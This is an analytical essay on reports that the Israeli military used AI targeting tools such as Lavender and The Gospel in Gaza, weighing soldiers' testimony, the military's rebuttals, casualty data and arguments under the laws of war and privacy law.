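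According to the Post's sources, the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. Another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. But the Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or The Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, so not every check was as short as the 20 seconds B. described.

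Soldiers may have had time to vet each target despite the speed of the bombing. Elliott calculated from air force figures that Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the centre that produced targets. If 100 of them were vetting targets at any one time, each target could have received almost three hours of one soldier's work. Many of the first targets also came from a list compiled before the war, and the blanket approval of Lavender came later.

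The military told the Post that, "if anything", the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. It gave the Post no figures to support this. It had been making the same argument since the start of the war, and OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that it credited The Gospel with reducing civilian casualties. The claim could be true of an average strike even if the tools increased total deaths, because they also made more strikes possible.

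### The film "NAZA"

"NAZA", a documentary by Rachel Szor and Abraham, opened at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. Its title is the Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage. Abraham had already reported much of what the 24 soldiers in the film describe, including attacks on family homes.

In The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, Abraham said that the expected civilian deaths in a strike could reach 500, up from the roughly 300 that a source had given him in 2024 for an attack on a brigade commander. Officers in the film also described an AI-assisted system that used data from thousands of hacked phones. They said that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, could be enough to trigger a strike. This involves listening inside the home, which goes beyond the location alerts described in earlier accounts of "Where's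 Daddy?".

The IDF rejected the allegations on 11 September, saying that nobody could verify whether the speakers had served in the military and that only people select and approve strikes. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military issued a detailed rebuttal on 1 October. The military said it had never planned or approved a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number", and that its binding directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. This is the most direct official answer to the claims about limits, but it covers only written directives and automatic approval. Officers could still have treated a number as the most they could approve without asking a superior.

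The military's main criticism was that intelligence staff see only the early stages of planning a strike. i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports its argument that an interviewee might remember a first estimate of the civilians in an area without knowing what precautions came later. The military also said the film gave no dates, places or casualty figures for the strikes it described. The point about early estimates is a reasonable objection to the figure of 500, which could be one, but it is much weaker against testimony about checking names, which was the interviewees' own job.

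### How independent the accounts are

The interviewee counts in Abraham's three projects (seven, six and 24) cannot simply be added together, because all the interviewees are anonymous, the same people may appear in more than one project, and Abraham and Szor say they had already published some of the film's testimony as news reports. The Guardian's April 2024 coverage was not separate confirmation, since Fortune (2024) reported that +972 Magazine had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper.

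In the Washington Post's own interviews, three people said that Lavender scores individuals, and others described weaker checks. The newspaper's sources may overlap with Abraham's. This is hard to rule out because people who discuss secret military technology without permission risk prosecution and conceal their identities. The reported limits on civilian deaths have more support. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member, and Kingsley's investigation for the New York Times put it at 20.

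The case that the military relaxed its checks is therefore fairly strong. The three best-known figures (37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10 percent) are less secure because they all come from Abraham's investigation of April 2024. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test such reports unless the military gives them access to its systems.

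### What the casualty records can show

Gaza's authorities had counted about 14,800 deaths by the ceasefire of late November 2023, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women. United Nations figures show that at least 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. These family losses fit the officers' account of strikes on homes. Balmer (2026) reported in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* that the count had passed 73,000 by September 2026. The health ministry does not separate fighters from civilians.

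In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli military intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 percent. The military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not specify which. The remaining 83 percent may include fighters whom the military had not identified by name. The 8,900 would include any civilians whom the military had wrongly marked and recorded as fighters.

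None of these records shows which tool, if any, proposed a target. They also can't be used to separate the effect of the tools from that of the looser limits on civilian deaths, because the two effects multiply. In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes that each kill two civilians, 200 civilians die. Software that supplies five times as many targets would raise the total to 1,000, and so would looser limits that allow ten deaths per strike. Both changes together would raise it to 5,000. Of the 4,800 additional deaths, each change alone would account for 800, and the other 3,200 would result from the combination.

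The military was already using The Gospel in the 2021 war, which was less deadly than the 2014 war, so the tool alone was not enough to produce the death toll that followed October 2023. The comparison is rough, because the later war also lasted far longer, included a ground invasion and made junior militants targets in their homes. To separate the tool's effect from these other factors, investigators would need the military's file on each strike, showing where the target came from, who checked it, how many civilians the officers expected to kill and how many died.

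## Whether using the tools breaks the laws of war

Human Rights Watch's legal argument is about a way of using the tools, so it doesn't depend on identifying an unlawful strike. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The outputs of Lavender and The Gospel are unreliable and hard to check.
2. Officers act on these outputs without sufficient scrutiny or any additional information.
3. The resulting attacks harm civilians.
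4. Attacks made in this way therefore violate the rule of distinction or the duty to take feasible precautions.

Human Rights Watch made its own case that the tools are unreliable, but it took the claim that officers don't check the outputs properly from press reports and stated it only as a condition. If officers do check every output properly, the conclusion doesn't follow, however bad the software is. Later writers sometimes drop the condition. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), an academic paper, quotes the Q&A's words about "Israeli forces violating international humanitarian law" but omits the word "risk", so the warning reads as an accusation.

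Precautions are a better basis for the argument than distinction. In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, says the usual standard is that attackers need reasonable grounds to believe a target is lawful. An officer who skips feasible checks has breached the duty to verify, even if the target turns out to be a fighter. A civilian's death does not prove a breach, because it may be a lawful mistake made after careful checks. A war crime requires more than a breach of this duty, and Human Rights Watch's news release mentions criminal intent.

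### Scores, doubt and the word "terrorist"

Human Rights Watch goes too far in calling the algorithms in Lavender and The Gospel "impossible to check, source, or verify", because an officer can check whether an algorithm's answer is right without knowing how it was reached. The officer may not be able to find out why Lavender gave a man a high score, but can still listen to the man's calls or look for his name in captured files. The law requires verification of the target, not an explanation of the score. Opacity still does harm, because officers can't easily see which scores deserve the most suspicion, and investigators can't easily trace the cause of a mistake.

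The same distinction matters to the argument about civilian status. Human Rights Watch compared Lavender with predictive policing, which it says violates the presumption of innocence by processing data on people whom nobody suspects of a crime. It argued that scoring everyone in Gaza likewise reverses the presumption of civilian status. But the legal presumption governs the decision to attack, so a person loses the benefit of the doubt if a high score settles their status, but not if it only leads an analyst to investigate.

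An average error rate can hide how much doubt there is about a particular person. Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people and 100 of them were civilians, in line with the 10 percent error rate that intelligence officers reported. If 800 were clear cases, including 16 civilians, and 200 were borderline cases, including 84 civilians, each borderline person would have a 42 percent chance of being a civilian. The law sets no percentage at which doubt begins, but an officer could hardly claim to have no doubt about such a person, and the 10 percent average would not help the officer decide.

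Human Rights Watch also objected to the label "terrorist", which neither human rights law nor the law of war defines. Under the law of war, what matters is whether someone belongs to an organised armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Israeli military authorities in the West Bank have used the label much more broadly, banning Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detaining people for membership. Human Rights Watch warned that similar definitions in Lavender's training data would put more civilians at risk, but it had no evidence that the military had used them there. Testimony that Lavender's developers included civil defence workers in the training data supports this worry more directly.

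Human Rights Watch wrote that the label could expose someone to arrest or lethal attack without the evidence that international law requires for criminal wrongdoing. This objection is fair for arrests but weaker for attacks, because an army in an armed conflict may attack an enemy fighter without proving a crime. The army instead needs evidence of his status or conduct.

### Whether later review is enough

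Five months before the Q&A, the Israeli legal researchers Mimran and Dahan (2024) responded to the press reports about Lavender in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*. They wrote that a 20-second check would be "alarming" if the reports were accurate, but argued that it came at a very early stage. By their account, an intelligence officer's decision then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review the target and sometimes reject it. If every target gets this review, Human Rights Watch's claim about scrutiny is false and its conclusion doesn't follow.

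Elliott tested whether the military had enough lawyers. Mimran had put the maximum at about 50, and Elliott assumed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time in the first week. At 36 targets an hour, each target would have received about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. That might be enough to assess a well-prepared file, but not to reinvestigate whether a man belongs to Hamas. Cox replied that armies don't need a lawyer to review every file, though such review is a best practice when feasible. This is a reasonable defence of the military, but it undermines Mimran and Dahan's answer to the 20-second checks, because that answer relies on lawyers reviewing the targets that Lavender suggests.

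The number of reviews also matters less than their independence. Suppose a list of 1,000 names contains 100 civilians, and a careful reviewer with separate evidence catches 80 percent of the mistakes. One such review would leave 20 civilians on the list, and a second would leave four. If the second reviewer saw only the first one's conclusion and accepted it, 20 would remain. If both accepted the software's answer, all 100 would remain. The Washington Post's report that senior commanders couldn't see whether a finding came from an algorithm therefore weakens the defence. A lawyer in the target room may carefully weigh the expected civilian deaths but assume that the target is a fighter.

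Automation bias makes this kind of deference more likely. Human Rights Watch cited studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs even when other information contradicted them. Mimran and Dahan agree that the bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, when officers are under constant pressure to act. Schmitt says that soldiers often trust their own instincts over a machine, and that commanders are especially reluctant to give up control. Both tendencies are real, but the available testimony from Gaza describes deference. B. said he trusted the statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, and officers who needed more targets had another reason not to question the list.

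Automation bias isn't itself a violation of the laws of war, and it doesn't excuse one. The duty to take precautions applies to those who plan attacks as well as to the analysts who use the software. Commanders who know that tired staff tend to approve whatever the software suggests can require a second source, hide the software's score until an analyst has reached a view, or record how often analysts reject a name. Commanders who don't take such steps when they are feasible are partly responsible for the failure.

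Schmitt considers the criticism of the 20-second checks "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context", since other steps come before and after. But he adds that while an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, someone who may be taking part in hostilities and isn't in a firefight demands "far greater effort". A suspected junior militant at home is much closer to the second case. Schmitt also says that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the Israeli military uses the tools, and he finds reports that officers accepted recommendations without checking them "especially troubling". He and Human Rights Watch largely agree that doing so would be wrong, and disagree mainly about what officers did.

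The precautions the law requires depend on what is feasible in the circumstances, including how urgent an attack is. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks, Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't create its own time pressure and then use it to excuse skipped precautions. The argument is persuasive when a delay would do little harm. Israel urgently needed to stop rocket fire in October 2023, but Elliott doubted that all 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours were active launch sites, and Israel had no ground troops in Gaza to protect when the bombing began. When officers expected a man to be at home night after night, they could usually have taken another hour to check.

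### Homes and power targets

Going home doesn't make a fighter immune from attack. Human Rights Watch accepted this for military commanders, as long as the attack meets all the other rules. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses "Where's Daddy?" and Lavender to examine how the duty to verify targets applies to such software. Even when officers have correctly identified a man as a fighter, they must also check that he is in the house.

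The duty to take precautions also covers timing. If forces could attack a militant on an empty road with a similar chance of success, waiting until he was with his family would be hard to defend. The intelligence officers described bombing men at home as the easier option, not the only one, which would undercut any claim that the military couldn't find them anywhere else. Convenience alone doesn't make another time or place infeasible. Forces must also weigh the risk to bystanders against the expected military advantage, so killing a brigade commander may justify a risk that killing a new recruit would not. A standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths would not replace the assessment the law requires for each attack, even if officers treated it as permission.

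The phone-based population estimates complicate that assessment. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker could reasonably expect. If an officer reasonably but wrongly believed that a house held two people, his strike could pass the test even if it would clearly have been excessive had he known that the house held 20. The legal issue is then whether he should have relied on the estimate. Relying on it without another check became harder to defend once American officers began to warn about the model in November 2023.

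Power targets raise a different problem, because the law has no such category. An attacker may strike a tower block only if it is a military objective, and must then apply the rules on proportionality and precautions. Frightening civilians into pressuring Hamas is not a military advantage that can make a building a lawful target. Additional Protocol I separately forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The reported label doesn't prove that every strike on a tower was unlawful, since an armed group may have been using the building. But if Hamas used half of one floor, the attacker would still have to consider the people on the other floors and whether a smaller attack would be enough. Schmitt notes that better information about which part of a building has a military use can help planners choose a smaller attack.

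### The comparison with human error

Analysts without software also make mistakes, such as overlooking reports, relying on old information and misreading intelligence. Schmitt argues that The Gospel and Lavender can bring relevant information together faster and leave analysts more time to assess it. He thinks it arguable that failing to use such tools could sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions. *Beyond The Headlines* (2024), published by West Point's law blog Articles of War, blames much of the criticism on misunderstandings of how militaries work and what AI tools can do.

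A tool with a 5 percent error rate is better than analysts with a 10 percent error rate if both examine the same people and the same checks follow. But in Gaza, the military reportedly used Lavender to find junior operatives whose homes it had not routinely attacked before. The military probably would not have attacked many of these homes without a recommendation from Lavender. Comparing the software with a human analyst leaves out this change in whom the military targeted.

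In an analysis for RUSI, Noah Sylvia faults the military's purpose in using the tools. Sylvia accepts that machine learning could help analysts build a more rigorous picture of a target. With a high threshold, it could reduce deaths from mistaken identity, while a low threshold could produce an "effectively indiscriminate campaign". Sylvia argues that the military put speed ahead of accuracy, although it could have used the time it saved to check each target more thoroughly. Article 36, a British campaign group, responds similarly to governments that promise greater precision. It says the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation".

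Attacking more targets isn't unlawful in itself, because the law sets no maximum. Evidence that the military did so would not show a violation without evidence about how it checked the targets. Sylvia's criticism becomes a legal one if officers expanded the list by accepting weaker evidence, or produced names faster than anyone could check them. The testimony about lower thresholds and quotas describes both.

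This also limits what a legal review of the software can achieve. Mimran and Dahan want states to review tools such as Lavender before deployment under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which covers new weapons. Israel is not a party to the protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review binds states that haven't joined. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, published by Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that Lavender and The Gospel could in principle pass such a review, because the main problem is how officers use them. Reviewers might approve Lavender on condition that analysts confirm each name independently, but they couldn't ensure that analysts did so under pressure.

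### From risk to systematic violation

A later paper, Andersin's *The use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the law of targeting* (2025), examines Lavender in more detail, together with facial recognition. According to a summary by the research library Altiorem, the paper concludes that such systems can support military decisions but carry significant legal and humanitarian risks when armies use them quickly and on a large scale. To comply with the law, armies would have to slow their decisions down, review targets thoroughly, teach commanders how the technology works and use more representative training data. These measures demand more than telling officers not to rely solely on a machine, because the military would have to give up some of the speed for which it adopted the tools.

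Woodcock and Rehak went further in their June 2026 paper "Automating civilian harm", arguing that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international humanitarian law. According to the introduction to the German version of their interview, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), they want such systems shut down immediately. Woodcock, an international lawyer, agrees with Mimran and Dahan that Lavender belongs to an early stage of the process. But she says its results pass into systems for coordination and timing and finally into attack schedules, with everyone above the threshold becoming a target.

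Using a score threshold could support a finding of systematic violations. A commander who attacks everyone above a given score, knowing that about one in ten is a civilian, has accepted those mistakes as part of the method and can't describe them as isolated accidents. But every way of choosing targets produces some errors, so the finding also depends on what officers do to remove them. The military says that being listed in Lavender is never enough for an attack, while Abraham's sources say that for a time it was. If the sources are right, "systematic" fairly describes that period. It would be harder to justify for the whole war, since the officers disagree about how long the practice lasted.

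In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a November 2026 article for +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel argues that judging strikes one by one misses their combined scale. In his account, AI produced targets at unprecedented speed and gave mass bombardment "the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions". This criticism could apply even if officers had checked every name. The rule of proportionality compares an attack's expected harm with its expected advantage. If officers approved 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill five civilians, 5,000 people could die without anyone having to decide whether that total was acceptable.

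Scale still matters legally, however. The duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, and charges of crimes against humanity or genocide depend on a wider pattern or intent. Ben Daniel is right that a file on one strike may show neither. But the number of strikes can't prove intent by itself, and investigators would need orders, policies or statements by leaders to connect the individual decisions.

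### Privacy

The privacy argument applies whether or not officers checked the tools' outputs. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has joined, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The UN committee that interprets the treaty requires any interference to be necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel's surveillance of nearly everyone in Gaza appears to fail this test. It also told Israel's privacy regulator about the personal data, including family surnames, that it found on the military's website.

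Israel has long denied that the treaty applies outside its own territory. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel kept significant control over life in Gaza before the war and had duties to the population as an occupying power. It adds that governments must respect people's privacy wherever they live, because digital surveillance easily crosses borders.

The argument is strongest for data that Israel collected before October 2023. Once fighting begins, the laws of war take precedence, and Human Rights Watch concedes that they may change what counts as "arbitrary". Intercepting a suspected fighter's calls during a war is much easier to justify than recording a whole population in case the data become useful. But wartime collection can also be broad. According to Articles of War, the military reportedly used facial recognition at checkpoints in Gaza to collect Palestinians' biometric data without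 their knowledge or consent.

A privacy violation doesn't automatically make a later attack unlawful. If illegally collected data correctly identified a fighter, and the attack met all the rules of targeting, the breach would be the surveillance, not the attack. The Q&A left open whether the military could use such data at all. In its 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch took a firmer position, saying militaries must not use data repurposed beyond the legitimate aim it was collected for.

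### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch wrote the briefing for talks on military AI between governments and other groups in Geneva in June 2026. It joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it had co-founded, in asking all states for an immediate moratorium on using "any AI system" as "the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had put safeguards in place, including meaningful human control, explainable systems and a ban on unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights. Human Rights Watch also called on states to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force.

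The briefing states the 2024 findings more confidently than the original news release did. Human Rights Watch now says it "documented" Israel's use of four tools that "rely on" faulty data, while the release said that they "appear to rely on" such data. The briefing adds no new evidence of its own from Gaza, and its account of the checks on Lavender still comes from +972 Magazine. It also cites other wars to argue for a moratorium, including the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, in which US forces reportedly used AI to identify priority targets.

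Human Rights Watch also argued that attackers have to anticipate the effects of their methods, but simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how an AI system will behave. Results from one conflict may not apply to another. A military that deploys a system before understanding its effects lacks information it needs to follow the law. This argument could support a moratorium even for an army whose officers review targets carefully. It is more convincing for a system whose output largely determines an attack than for one that suggests a building for analysts to investigate using other sources.

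In 2024 Human Rights Watch asked Israel not to base any targeting decision solely on a machine learning tool's recommendation. The new demand is wider, but the briefing doesn't define "the basis". A strict reading would require states to stop using AI to propose targets even if people reviewed every proposal, while a looser one would let them continue as long as the final decision rested on other evidence. The moratorium might also miss some of the tools that Human Rights Watch criticised in Gaza, because the briefing covers AI systems and, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges in it, only some of the four tools use AI. For example, a count of a building's occupants based on phone data can mislead a commander without using AI.
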